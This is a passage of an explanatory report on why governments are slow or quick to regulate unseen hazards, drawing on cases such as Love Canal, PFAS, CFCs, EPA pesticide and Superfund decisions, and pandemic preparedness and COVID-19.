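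Several governments have since moved back towards nuclear power despite fear of radiation. Japan had no reactors running for almost two years from September 2013, but in 2025 its government dropped the aim of reducing the country's dependence on nuclear power as far as possible. In January 2026, the company that had run Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. Switzerland banned new plants after a referendum in 2017, but in 2025 its government proposed lifting the ban. Belgium also repealed its 2003 nuclear phase-out law in 2025.

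Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, after a short delay because of the energy crisis. Friedrich Merz, who became chancellor in 2025, has called the exit a mistake, but reversing it would require much more than repealing a law because the operators have begun dismantling the plants. An accident's lasting effect may therefore depend partly on whether companies have taken irreversible steps before public concern fades.

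### What an event needs besides visible damage

Visible damage alone often fails to change the law. In December 1976, the tanker Argo Merchant broke up off Nantucket and spilled more than 7 million gallons of oil. Congress tightened tanker safety rules in 1978 but could not agree on a broad liability law over the next decade, partly because legislators disagreed over whether it should override stricter state laws. The Exxon Valdez spill made it embarrassing for them to keep delaying a law they were already debating.

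Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes points to the same conclusion. Both visibly destroy buildings, but he found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that influenced state policy as much as the major earthquakes had. California passed laws on school buildings after an earthquake in 1933, and on hospitals and construction near fault lines after another in 1971. The federal government had an earthquake programme from 1977 but no equivalent for wind until 2004.

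He attributes much of the difference to experts. Seismologists and engineers had professional societies, allies in government and proposals ready when an earthquake struck, whereas there were few hurricane specialists. Earthquakes also strike without warning, which he thinks makes people dread them more, and engineers can reduce the damage without unpopular limits on where people build. Legislators are more likely to act when few voters resent the remedy, so this last advantage doesn't depend on how people perceive the hazard.

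To change the law, an event also needs an explanation that points to a remedy. Birkland notes that people blamed the Exxon Valdez spill on an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. If the captain alone was at fault, the remedy was to punish him. Legislators would have reason to require double hulls only if they thought ships would sometimes hit rocks whoever was in charge.

These conditions can make up for an invisible cause. In 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box infected hundreds of people with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* and killed four children. Nobody could see the bacteria, but doctors could identify the strain, the victims were identifiable, and investigators traced the infections to the meat. The following year, the US Department of Agriculture used a decades-old food safety law to ban the strain from raw ground beef, so the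 change would not appear in a count of new statutes.

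## How have regulators treated chemicals that people cannot see?

Agencies have made hundreds of decisions about chemicals under the same few laws, so researchers can study what officials do as well as what the public fears. Governments have acted at very different speeds. Congress passed a law on abandoned chemical waste 28 months after Love Canal became national news, and governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer 13 years after scientists first warned about it. Companies had made PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, for nearly 80 years before the United States limited any of them in drinking water.

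### Love Canal

Between 1942 and 1953, Hooker Chemical buried about 21,000 tons of waste in an unfinished canal in Niagara Falls, New York. It sold the land to the school board for one dollar, with a warning in the deed. A school and houses were later built on and around the site. Residents complained about smells and residues for years. After heavy rain and snow in the mid-1970s, chemicals seeped into basements and old drums came to the surface. Most Americans first heard of the place in August 1978, when New York's health commissioner advised pregnant women and small children to leave and President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency.

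In May 1980, the EPA announced that a small study had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. The study lacked a proper control group, but two days later residents held two EPA officials in a house for several hours. President Carter soon agreed to help hundreds more families move. Congress passed the Superfund law that December, in what *Superfund and real risks* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1994) calls a "highly charged atmosphere". The law taxed chemical and oil companies to pay for cleaning up abandoned sites. It also made companies liable for old waste even if they had dumped it legally.

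Love Canal was only partly an unseen hazard, because residents could smell the chemicals and see the sludge. They could not tell how much harm to expect, and later state studies found no clear rise in cancer overall. The residents also had a company to blame and an effective organiser, Lois Gibbs, whose son went to the school. But the law they helped bring about covers sites across the country, including many where no chemicals have seeped into basements.

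### PFAS

PFAS repel water, grease and dirt and withstand extreme heat, so manufacturers use them in rainwear, pans, firefighting foam and electronics. *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS* (European Court of Auditors, 2026) reports that industrial production began in the 1940s and counts about 10,000 PFAS, more than 1,400 of them in use. People cannot see or taste PFAS in drinking water. The American limit for the two best-known, PFOA and PFOS, is 4 parts per trillion, or about one drop in five Olympic swimming pools.

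In 1975, two university scientists found what appeared to be a fluorinated chemical in samples from blood banks and asked 3M, a leading manufacturer of such chemicals, whether its products might be the source. 3M did not tell the EPA until 1998 that one of them, PFOS, was in the blood of the general public. DuPont learned in the 1980s that another, PFOA, had reached local tap water from its plant in West Virginia. The contamination became public largely because a farmer whose cattle were dying sued DuPont in 1999 and his lawyer obtained the company's files. In 2005, DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle the EPA's claims that it had withheld information.

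Local residents had meanwhile brought a separate class action against DuPont. The settlement paid for a health study of about 69,000 people, and by 2012 a panel of scientists had found probable links between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. National attention grew after 2016, when the EPA issued a non-binding advisory level. A binding rule followed in April 2024, with limits of 4 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS, 10 for three other PFAS, and a further limit on certain mixtures (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*).

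On May 18, 2026, the EPA issued two proposals to change the 2024 rule. One would give water suppliers until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet the limits for PFOA and PFOS, and the other would remove the rule's other limits. Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program records in *PFAS in Drinking Water* that a federal appeals court had already refused to strike down the disputed limits without a full hearing. The court heard the case on September 18. According to Jones, the EPA had finalised neither proposal by November 21, so the 2024 rule remained the law.

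Other federal decisions on PFAS have been mixed. In August 2026, judges upheld the EPA's decision to treat PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under Superfund (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA's PFAS hazardous designation*). The following month, the EPA withdrew guidance on keeping PFAS out of drinking water. Two former officials told PBS News that the Trump administration had held up a study of which industries discharge the chemicals (*Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater*, 2026). Without such a study, regulators would find it harder to know which industries to regulate.

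The European Union was among the first to restrict harmful PFAS, but the auditors found that many remain unregulated and that a third of member states do not check whether companies obey the restrictions under chemicals law. A proposal to restrict the whole PFAS family passed its last scientific committee on November 19, 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) puts the legislation in early 2027.

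### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. Nobody could perceive any step in this process. The added ultraviolet light would cause extra skin cancers decades later, in patients who could not know that CFCs were responsible. Yet many Americans soon stopped buying aerosol sprays, and the US government banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

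In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the ozone hole had played little part in the talks because scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused it, although satellite pictures of the hole had probably increased public support for a treaty.

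| | First evidence | Wide public attention | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried chemical waste | Residents' complaints, by the 1960s | August 1978 | Superfund, December 1980 |
| PFAS in US drinking water | Blood samples, 1975 | After about 2016 | EPA limits, April 2024 |
| CFCs | A published calculation, 1974 | From 1974 for sprays, from 1985 for the ozone hole | US spray ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

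### Why were CFCs easier to regulate than PFAS?

CFCs were at least as intangible as PFAS, so the difference in speed must have other causes. One obvious cause is the availability of substitutes. Consumers could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants at once, and spray makers could use other propellants. Replacing the refrigerants was harder, but DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It announced its support for international limits the same year, and a company has less reason to fight a ban if it expects to sell the replacement.

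The American government also expected the Montreal Protocol to bring the United States far more than it cost. In a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited official estimates of about $3.6 trillion in American benefits by 2165, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, and $21 billion in costs.

Europe's reaction to CFCs suggests that producers' interests mattered. European governments had the same scientific papers as the Americans, but Britain and France, whose manufacturers exported CFCs, resisted strict limits for years. The European Community cut the use of CFCs in sprays by only 30%, while the United States banned most CFC sprays. American environmental groups were also stronger, so producers' interests may not explain the whole difference.

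PFAS had none of these advantages. They have far more uses than CFCs, and some of the substitutes turned out to be similar chemicals. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, which is now among the chemicals whose limits the EPA wants to remove. The Montreal Protocol did not require anyone to remove CFCs from the stratosphere, whereas much of the cost of removing PFAS from drinking water falls on utilities and their customers, who did not make the chemicals. The utilities' association is suing over the 2024 rule.

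The cases also differed in who had access to the evidence. Molina and Rowland published their calculation in *Nature*, where any chemist could check it, while companies kept much of the early evidence on PFAS in their own files. An unseen hazard can remain unregulated for decades if only its maker is measuring it. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

### What did the EPA's own experts fear?

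In the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 agency officials ranked 31 environmental problems by how much risk remained under existing controls. They worked in four groups, on cancer, other diseases, ecological damage and harm to economic welfare, and did not combine the four rankings into one. Worker exposure to chemicals came near the top for health risk, alongside radon.

EJnet, an environmental campaigners' website, lists the results of opinion polls on the same problems. Public concern was high about chemical waste, water pollution and chemical plants, and medium about oil spills, pesticides, contaminated drinking water and worker exposure. It was low about indoor air pollution, consumer products and global warming. Oil spills were the most visible hazard on the list, but in these polls, taken before the Exxon Valdez spill, they worried people less than buried chemical waste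 did. Unseen hazards ranked both high and low, which is hard to explain if invisibility consistently raises or lowers concern.

According to GAO, a 1990 review by the EPA's Science Advisory Board confirmed that the agency's funding still matched public opinion better than scientific assessments. Detailed statutes were partly responsible, but Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, also blamed political and public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data for making it hard to set priorities objectively.

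The mismatch may also be smaller than it looks. A problem can rank low because the EPA is already controlling it, as the agency acknowledged in its study. Cutting the hazardous waste programme to match its rank might have made the waste more dangerous. Individual decisions would be a better test of how officials weigh risks.

### Pesticides

In *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992) studied the EPA's reviews, between 1975 and 1989, of 19 pesticides that caused cancer in laboratory animals and were approved for food crops. The EPA made a separate decision for each combination of pesticide and crop, 245 in all. It cancelled 96 uses, or 39%, and allowed most of the others with restrictions such as protective clothing.

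The law told the EPA to weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. Cropper and colleagues tested whether it did so with a probit model, which estimates how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. In simplified form, it was

P(cancel) = Φ(*a* × risk − *b* × benefits + *c* × comments),

where Φ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Benefits were the losses farmers would suffer in the first year without the pesticide. Comments recorded whether environmental groups, farmers' organisations or academics had responded to the EPA's proposed decision.

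The EPA was more likely to cancel riskier pesticide uses and less likely to cancel valuable ones. Every extra $1 million in benefits lowered the probability of cancellation by about one percentage point. Organised pressure also had a large effect. Environmental groups commented on 73% of the uses that the EPA cancelled and 33% of those it kept. Their comments had about twice the effect of comments from farmers' organisations, although comments from farmers and academics together had a larger effect. Risk may explain some of this apparent influence, because environmental groups commented more often on pesticides that endangered marine life.

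The ratio *a*/*b* shows how much farm income the EPA would give up to prevent one case of cancer, where *a* is the coefficient on cancer risk and *b* is the coefficient on farmers' lost income. For pesticide applicators, *a* was 0.00067 for each additional lifetime case per million people exposed, and *b* was 0.066 for each $1 million. If 10,000 people apply the pesticide over 35-year careers, the coefficient for one case a year is 0.00067 × 35 × 1,000,000/10,000, or 2.35. Dividing this by 0.066 gives about $35 million per case. The same calculation for 210 million consumers exposed over 70 years gives only $60,000.

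Consumers nevertheless faced more cancers in total than applicators. The median use gave each applicator an extra lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000, or 0.1 cases among 10,000 people. It gave each consumer a risk of 2.3 in 100 million, or about five cases among 210 million people. The EPA apparently gave the least weight to the victims who were hardest to identify. Cropper and colleagues suggest that applicators are easier to identify and face much greater individual risks.

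Both values are rough. The $35 million has a standard error of nearly $20 million and depends on the assumed number of applicators. It would be $355 million if there were 1,000. The effect of consumers' risk was statistically significant in only one of the three main versions of the model. Officials also knew that the estimates of consumers' risk were too high, because they were based on the assumptions that farmers treated every acre and that residues reached the legal maximum.

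The EPA also had ways to protect consumers other than cancellation. *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, a later thesis covering 2,722 uses, found that dietary risk influenced measures to reduce exposure more than it influenced cancellations. The EPA may therefore have cared more about consumers than the $60,000 figure implies.

In a companion article, Cropper, Evans and colleagues report that, after the public responded, the EPA reversed 39% of its proposed cancellations and 16% of its proposals to let a use continue. It first proposed cancelling only 4 of the 18 food uses of ethylene dibromide, the fumigant that had alarmed the public, but eventually cancelled all 18. New evidence of contaminated groundwater had appeared in the meantime, so the EPA could have been responding to the evidence, the alarm or both.

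### Superfund cleanups

The EPA acted very differently when it cleaned up hazardous waste. In their book *Calculating Risks?*, James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi examined 150 Superfund sites where cleanups would cost $2.2 billion and prevent an estimated 731 cases of cancer. That is an average of $3 million per case, but the Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste* reports that the cost exceeded $100 million per case at 101 of the sites. People lived on only 14 of the 150 sites, and at many of the others the EPA was protecting people who might move there in the future.

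*Calculating Risks?*, Porter's review of the book, quotes the finding that 95% of spending removes just 0.5% of the cancer risk. If these shares applied exactly to the 150 sites, the least efficient 95% of spending would come to about $570 million per cancer case prevented, and the other 5% to about $150,000.

In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) examined cleanup decisions at 130 waste sites. They found that political factors and biases in risk perception largely determined how much risk officials were willing to leave in place. Officials did not distinguish between risks to people living near the waste and risks to hypothetical future residents. Politics affected cost most at the least efficient cleanups. Communities with high voter turnout or strong environmental groups got more of the EPA's attention, according to the Independent Institute.

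Congress was partly responsible for this. In 1986, it told the EPA to prefer permanent cleanups to containing the waste, because legislators suspected the Reagan administration of favouring polluters. Hamilton and Viscusi counted only cancer risks. A critic in *The Superfund Debate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, objected that the main danger at old mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean, is often damage to the nervous system from lead. Including that damage would make some cleanups seem more worthwhile, but it could hardly justify cleaning a site where almost nobody comes into contact with the waste.

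The two programmes show that the same agency can undervalue the statistical victims of one hazard while spending lavishly to protect hypothetical victims of another. Pesticide law required the EPA to consider costs, and organised farmers stood to lose from a ban. Superfund law demanded strict cleanups, funded mostly by polluters and a tax on industry. The public also cared more about waste. *Cleaning Up Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1996) calls it Americans' top environmental concern.

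### Do governments spend more on unseen dangers?

American regulators seem stricter about chemicals than about accidents, judging by the cost of rules per life saved. Viscusi (1996), in *Economic Foundations of the Current Regulatory Reform Efforts*, listed this cost for 33 final, proposed or rejected rules and treated anything under $5 million as worthwhile. Of the 20 rules that did not meet this standard, 19 dealt with toxic or radioactive substances. Most of the 13 that met it dealt with accidents.

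Some of the difference comes from the agencies, since the Department of Transportation weighs costs against benefits and the EPA is often not allowed to. But the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued rules of both kinds.

| OSHA rule | Main danger | Cost per life saved (millions of 1984 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Underground construction | Accidents | 0.3 |
| Servicing wheel rims | Accidents | 0.5 |
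| Crane platforms | Accidents | 1.2 |
| Concrete and masonry | Accidents | 1.4 |
| Grain dust | Explosions | 5.3 |
| Benzene | Cancer | 17.1 |
| Ethylene oxide | Cancer | 25.6 |
| Asbestos | Cancer | 89.3 |
| Formaldehyde | Cancer | 72,000 |

OSHA was willing to impose much higher costs to prevent delayed, invisible harm than to prevent a fall or a collapse. Congress may again be the reason, because it required OSHA to protect workers from health hazards as far as "feasible". The Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that this meant as far as possible, whether or not the benefits justified the cost.

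The figures also exaggerate the contrast. In 1998, the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling pointed out that John Morrall, the economist who compiled most of them, had discounted future deaths by 10% a year. At that rate, preventing a death in 20 years counts as preventing only 0.15 deaths now, so a cancer rule looks nearly seven times as expensive. Assuming a 20-year delay and no discounting, the benzene rule would cost about $2.5 million per life and the ethylene oxide rule about $3.8 million. Both would still cost more than the rules on construction accidents, but they would pass Viscusi's test, while the asbestos and formaldehyde rules would still fail it.

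### Exposure, perceived risk and dose

Living near a chemical hazard does not by itself make people want stricter rules. Kang, Goldsmith and colleagues (2025) combined a 2021 survey of Texas adults with the locations of toxic sites. People who lived near many sites worried more about pollution, especially if the sites were conspicuous, like petrol stations. According to a summary from Texas A&M, perceived risk predicted support for medical testing, subsidised healthcare and tighter limits on toxic substances, but proximity did not translate directly into support.

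This suggests that regulators cannot infer public demand from a map of contamination. It does not prove that raising perceived risk would raise demand, because people who already favour government action may also be more likely to call pollution dangerous. Support for subsidised healthcare, in particular, probably depends on party politics as much as on chemicals.

Information can also calm people down. *Private Values of Risk Tradeoffs at Superfund Sites* used house prices to estimate what residents would pay to avoid the cancer risk from nearby waste, and found that they would pay less after the EPA published its assessment of the site. This implies that they had imagined a worse risk than the EPA described.

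Lay people and specialists also think differently about how much of a chemical is dangerous. In *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992), Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed the public and members of the Society of Toxicology. Toxicologists thought the danger depended heavily on the dose, while members of the public were much more inclined to think that any exposure to a toxic or cancer-causing substance was likely to harm them.

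People who do not distinguish between large and small doses of a chemical will want to ban it when a toxicologist would want only to limit it. This idea has also influenced legislation. From 1958, the Delaney Clause prohibited any amount of a food additive that caused cancer in animals. If voters think this way, a more sensitive instrument could increase demand for regulation by finding traces that earlier instruments missed, even if the danger has not increased.

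The toxicologists, however, were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on humans, and those who worked in industry tended to see less danger than those in universities or government. Ann Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a similar pattern for nuclear risks, which worried university scientists more than those who worked as business consultants. Kraus and colleagues concluded that weaknesses in the science and disputes among experts may contribute to controversy as much as public misconceptions do.

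### Should regulators follow public fears?

Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm leads Congress to write rigid laws, agencies fill gaps in the science with cautious assumptions, and the resulting warnings cause more alarm. One of his examples was a New Hampshire waste site from a case he had heard. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. The government wanted a company to spend another $9.3 million to make it safe for 245 days, although the site was a swamp and no children played there. Breyer proposed a small group of experienced civil servants who could move money from such projects to ones that would save more lives.

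Sunstein reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. In 1999, he and the economist Timur Kuran described "availability cascades", in which people take a danger seriously because others are talking about it, and their concern persuades more people. Love Canal was one of their main examples. Sunstein also argued that people who feel strongly about a bad outcome tend to neglect its probability. He wanted agencies to use cost-benefit analysis as a check on both alarm and indifference, which would also mean doing more about neglected hazards such as radon.

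Slovic replied that experts' figures also contain value judgements. He pointed out that between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous measured by deaths per miner. A mine owner and a miner may reasonably prefer different measures. Slovic argued that the public should take part in assessing risks because its idea of risk includes consent, fairness and the fate of future generations. A count of deaths omits these. In 2006, he, Dan Kahan and others argued that Sunstein mistook many disputes about values for errors of fact.

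Sunstein accepts that regulators should respect people's values, and Slovic accepts that people can get facts wrong. They disagree mainly about how many public fears are factual errors and who should decide. Breyer and Sunstein have the better case where people ignore dose or where a cleanup protects nobody, since people who learned the facts might well prefer to spend the money elsewhere. Slovic has the better case on questions such as who should pay to remove PFAS from a town's water. A toxicologist can estimate how many illnesses a filter would prevent, but has no special authority to decide whether the manufacturer or the residents should pay for it.

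## Why do governments neglect pandemic preparation between outbreaks?

Health officials can rarely prove that preparing for a pandemic worked, because success means an outbreak that never happens or that kills fewer people than it might have. A water company, by contrast, can show that a filter removes PFAS by testing the water before and after. American election results suggest that voters give presidents little credit for preparing for disasters, although most people favour prevention when asked.

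A virus is invisible, but within weeks an outbreak produces sick people and full hospitals. The deaths that a stockpile prevents never become visible, so a successful precaution can look just like an unnecessary one. In 1976, for example, after a new swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The government stopped in December after some of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came, and the virus had apparently stopped spreading months before the vaccinations began. But if the vaccine had stopped it, voters would have seen much the same result, with illness from the vaccine and none from the flu.

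### Do voters reward preparation?

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether Americans reward presidents for preparing for disasters. They divided federal programmes into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. For each county, they added up both kinds of spending over the three years before every presidential election from 1988 to 2004, and compared the totals with the vote for the president's party. In simplified form, their model was

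vote share = *a* × relief + *b* × preparedness + *c* × damage + *d* × previous vote share + county effect + year effect,

with spending and damage per person on a logarithmic scale. The county effect removes lasting differences between places, such as a strong Republican tradition, and the year effect removes national swings.

Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Nationally, the party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

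To estimate the value of preparedness, Healy and Malhotra compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in spending, or about $6.7 million nationally, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar spent therefore prevented $7.37 of damage in that cycle. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so Healy and Malhotra also counted later benefits, allowing 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear. Over four years these rates compound to 17% and 26%, so the total value of each dollar spent is 7.37/(1.17 × 1.26 − 1), or about $15.

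The next dollar spent would probably be worth less than this average, since governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. The estimate is also based on hazards such as floods and storms, so it may not apply to vaccines or disease surveillance.

Voters may have ignored preparedness because they simply like receiving money, rather than because preparedness is invisible. They rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris, which is highly visible. They also gave no more credit for large preparedness projects than for small ones. Healy and Malhotra could not properly test whether a preference for money explains how voters responded to preparedness, because only 0.4% of that spending went to individuals, and they had no measure of news coverage.

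### Do voters oppose prevention?

Later surveys are evidence against the idea that voters care only about relief. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation, a far larger share than the federal government did. Some respondents first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparation from about $44 million to $50 million. People who had lived through a disaster gave no more to preparation than anyone else, although direct experience often increases concern about a hazard.

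*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) is the main challenge to the explanation that voters undervalue prevention. It surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 about natural and public health disasters. When respondents had to choose, 69% put prevention before relief and 20% put relief first. They also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Even among Republicans and Trump voters, majorities thought the government had spent too little on pandemic preparation before COVID-19.

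Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes and found that between 1990 and 2022, voters approved nine of 11 state referendums on preventing natural disasters (82%), compared with 75% of state referendums in general. If one more of the 11 had failed, the rate would have been slightly below average, so this is only weak evidence that prevention is especially popular. But it does suggest that voters are willing to pay for it.

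The surveys and the election results can both be right, because survey respondents knew what each governor had spent on prevention and few real voters do. Gilens and colleagues suggest that people hear about relief because journalists cover disasters, but seldom hear about prevention. They also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief, which would give legislators less reason to publicise prevention.

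Inattention therefore seems to explain the neglect better than opposition does. But a hypothetical election about disaster spending cannot show how many people would still think about prevention if the candidates also disagreed about taxes or abortion.

### Why does an outbreak look small at first?

Even a government that is watching for an outbreak may act too late, because the early numbers are misleading. Suppose a country has 100 cases and the number doubles every three days. After 30 days it will have 102,400 cases (100 × 2¹⁰). Someone who saw the first increase of 100 and expected the same increase every three days would predict only 1,100.

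The table compares these figures with what would happen if measures such as social distancing lengthened the doubling time to eight days.

| Day | Cases without measures | Straight-line prediction | Cases with measures from day 0 | Cases with measures from day 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 130 | 200 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 | 367 | 3,200 |
| 27 | 51,200 | 1,000 | 1,037 | 9,051 |
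| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 | 1,345 | 11,738 |

Without measures, the country would have only about 3% as many cases on day 15 as on day 30. Yet a government that waits until day 15 to act ends up with almost nine times as many cases as one that acts at once. This calculation applies only to the early weeks, because real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour.

The tendency to underestimate this kind of growth is called exponential growth bias. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students at Swiss universities a similar problem, starting with 974 cases. Some were told that measures would cut daily growth from 26% to 9%, and estimated how many cases this would prevent in 30 days. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600. The median was 82,000 among students who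 were given doubling times instead of growth rates. Others estimated how much the measures would delay the country's millionth case. When these students were given doubling times, their median answer was 50 days, which was correct. People can badly underestimate the benefit of prevention even when they have all the numbers, but asking the question differently can remove much of the error.

Correcting people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth may also increase support for restrictions. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) describes three online studies of Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants underestimated the growth in cases over the previous five days by about 46%, and conservatives underestimated it more than liberals. In the second, participants who read a short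 warning that cases were doubling every three days, and that many people overlook this, recognised the growth better and supported social distancing more than the control group. In the third, everyone knew the doubling time, but some participants worked out future cases in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the other participants, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

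In *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021) repeated the third study with 124 German students that November. Students who worked in steps gave estimates 142% higher than the others did and were more in favour of limiting social contact. Support for closing restaurants or requiring masks hardly differed between the groups, and the difference in support for part-remote schooling was too small to be reliable.

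Even the result for contact limits is uncertain. Two statistical tests gave *p*-values of 0.037 and 0.013. A common correction for testing four measures would require a value below 0.0125, which the first misses clearly and the second narrowly. Jäckle and Ettensperger also found signs that 10–15% of the American participants in the earlier study had answered carelessly, which would have inflated their estimates. The two studies make it likely that people can learn to see the growth, but they are weaker evidence that this changes which rules people will accept.

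Living through an outbreak may not correct people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar found that this bias was greater among people in countries where COVID-19 was further advanced. Showing people past cases as raw numbers instead of a graph reduced it.

### COVID-19 as a counterexample

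Governments imposed some of the strictest peacetime rules on record to control COVID-19, which suggests that invisibility alone does not weaken the response to a hazard. China sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, in January 2020. That March, India told more than 1.3 billion people to stay at home, with about four hours' notice. New Zealand began its lockdown in the same week, when it had about 200 confirmed cases and no deaths.

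People could see the harm COVID-19 caused even though they could not see the virus. Television showed crowded Italian hospitals and army trucks carrying coffins out of Bergamo. The victims could be identified and died within weeks of infection, and New Zealanders could see in Italy what might happen to them. The disease was also new and hard to control, which tends to make people treat a hazard as a warning of worse to come. Some governments also had the legal powers they needed already. England's lockdown rules, for example, relied on a 1984 public health act. The response to COVID-19 therefore shows that governments do not ignore every hazard people cannot see, but it is much weaker evidence about hazards like radon, whose harm is delayed and whose victims nobody can identify.

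*Rapid assessment of psychological and epidemiological correlates of COVID-19 concern* reports that people worried more about COVID-19 when confirmed cases were higher in the world and in their own country. Anxious people also worried more. *Investigating seasonal changes in factors associated with COVID-19 concerns* reports that in Germany between 2020 and 2023, people with less education were consistently more concerned, and women usually were. These are correlations, but they suggest that people can stay attentive to laboratory figures when new ones arrive every day and friends are falling ill.

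Case counts were not the only influence on perceived risk. In early 2020, Sarah Dryhurst and colleagues surveyed nearly 7,000 people in ten countries and found that perceived risk was also related to personal experience of the virus, values, and what people heard from friends and family. In every country, people who saw more risk reported taking more precautions. *The Influence of Communication on College Students' Self–Other Risk Perceptions of COVID-19* reviews earlier research that is consistent with this finding. However, people were reporting their own behaviour, and those who take precautions do not necessarily want the government to require them.

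Trust may have mattered more than formal preparation in limiting COVID-19 infections. In a 2022 comparison of 177 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections where people trusted their government and one another. Scores on standard indexes of pandemic preparedness did not predict infection rates. The United States ranked first on one such index in 2019, then had one of the highest death tolls. Trust might partly reflect good government, so the comparison doesn't prove that trust reduced infections. But the results make preparedness harder to argue for, because even experts struggle to show which preparations work.

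### What happened after the emergency?

Funding for preparedness often rises after a scare and then shrinks. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress greatly expanded grants to help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. The grants fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. The federal government handed out most of the N95 masks in the national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not replaced most of them when COVID-19 arrived.

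COVID-19 did not clearly break this pattern. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion for the response and recovery. In September 2021, the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion, roughly 1.4% of that sum, over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics, but Congress never approved a programme on that scale. Some legislators also wanted less regulation next time. By that September, more than half of US states had passed laws limiting the emergency powers of health officials or governors. These legislators remembered the pandemic but were reacting to the restrictions, which people could see and feel much more easily than the infections they had prevented.

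Public support for prevention held up better than the funding. Gilens and colleagues repeated part of their survey in 2023 and found that support for spending more on prevention had fallen by only 6.6 points on a 100-point scale. Priorities can change much faster. Healy and Malhotra cite a poll from late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, in which 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern. The questions differed, which exaggerates the drop, but people can keep supporting a precaution after they stop thinking of it as urgent.

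International negotiations have also slowed. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. The agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding, does not bind anyone yet because countries cannot sign it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them.

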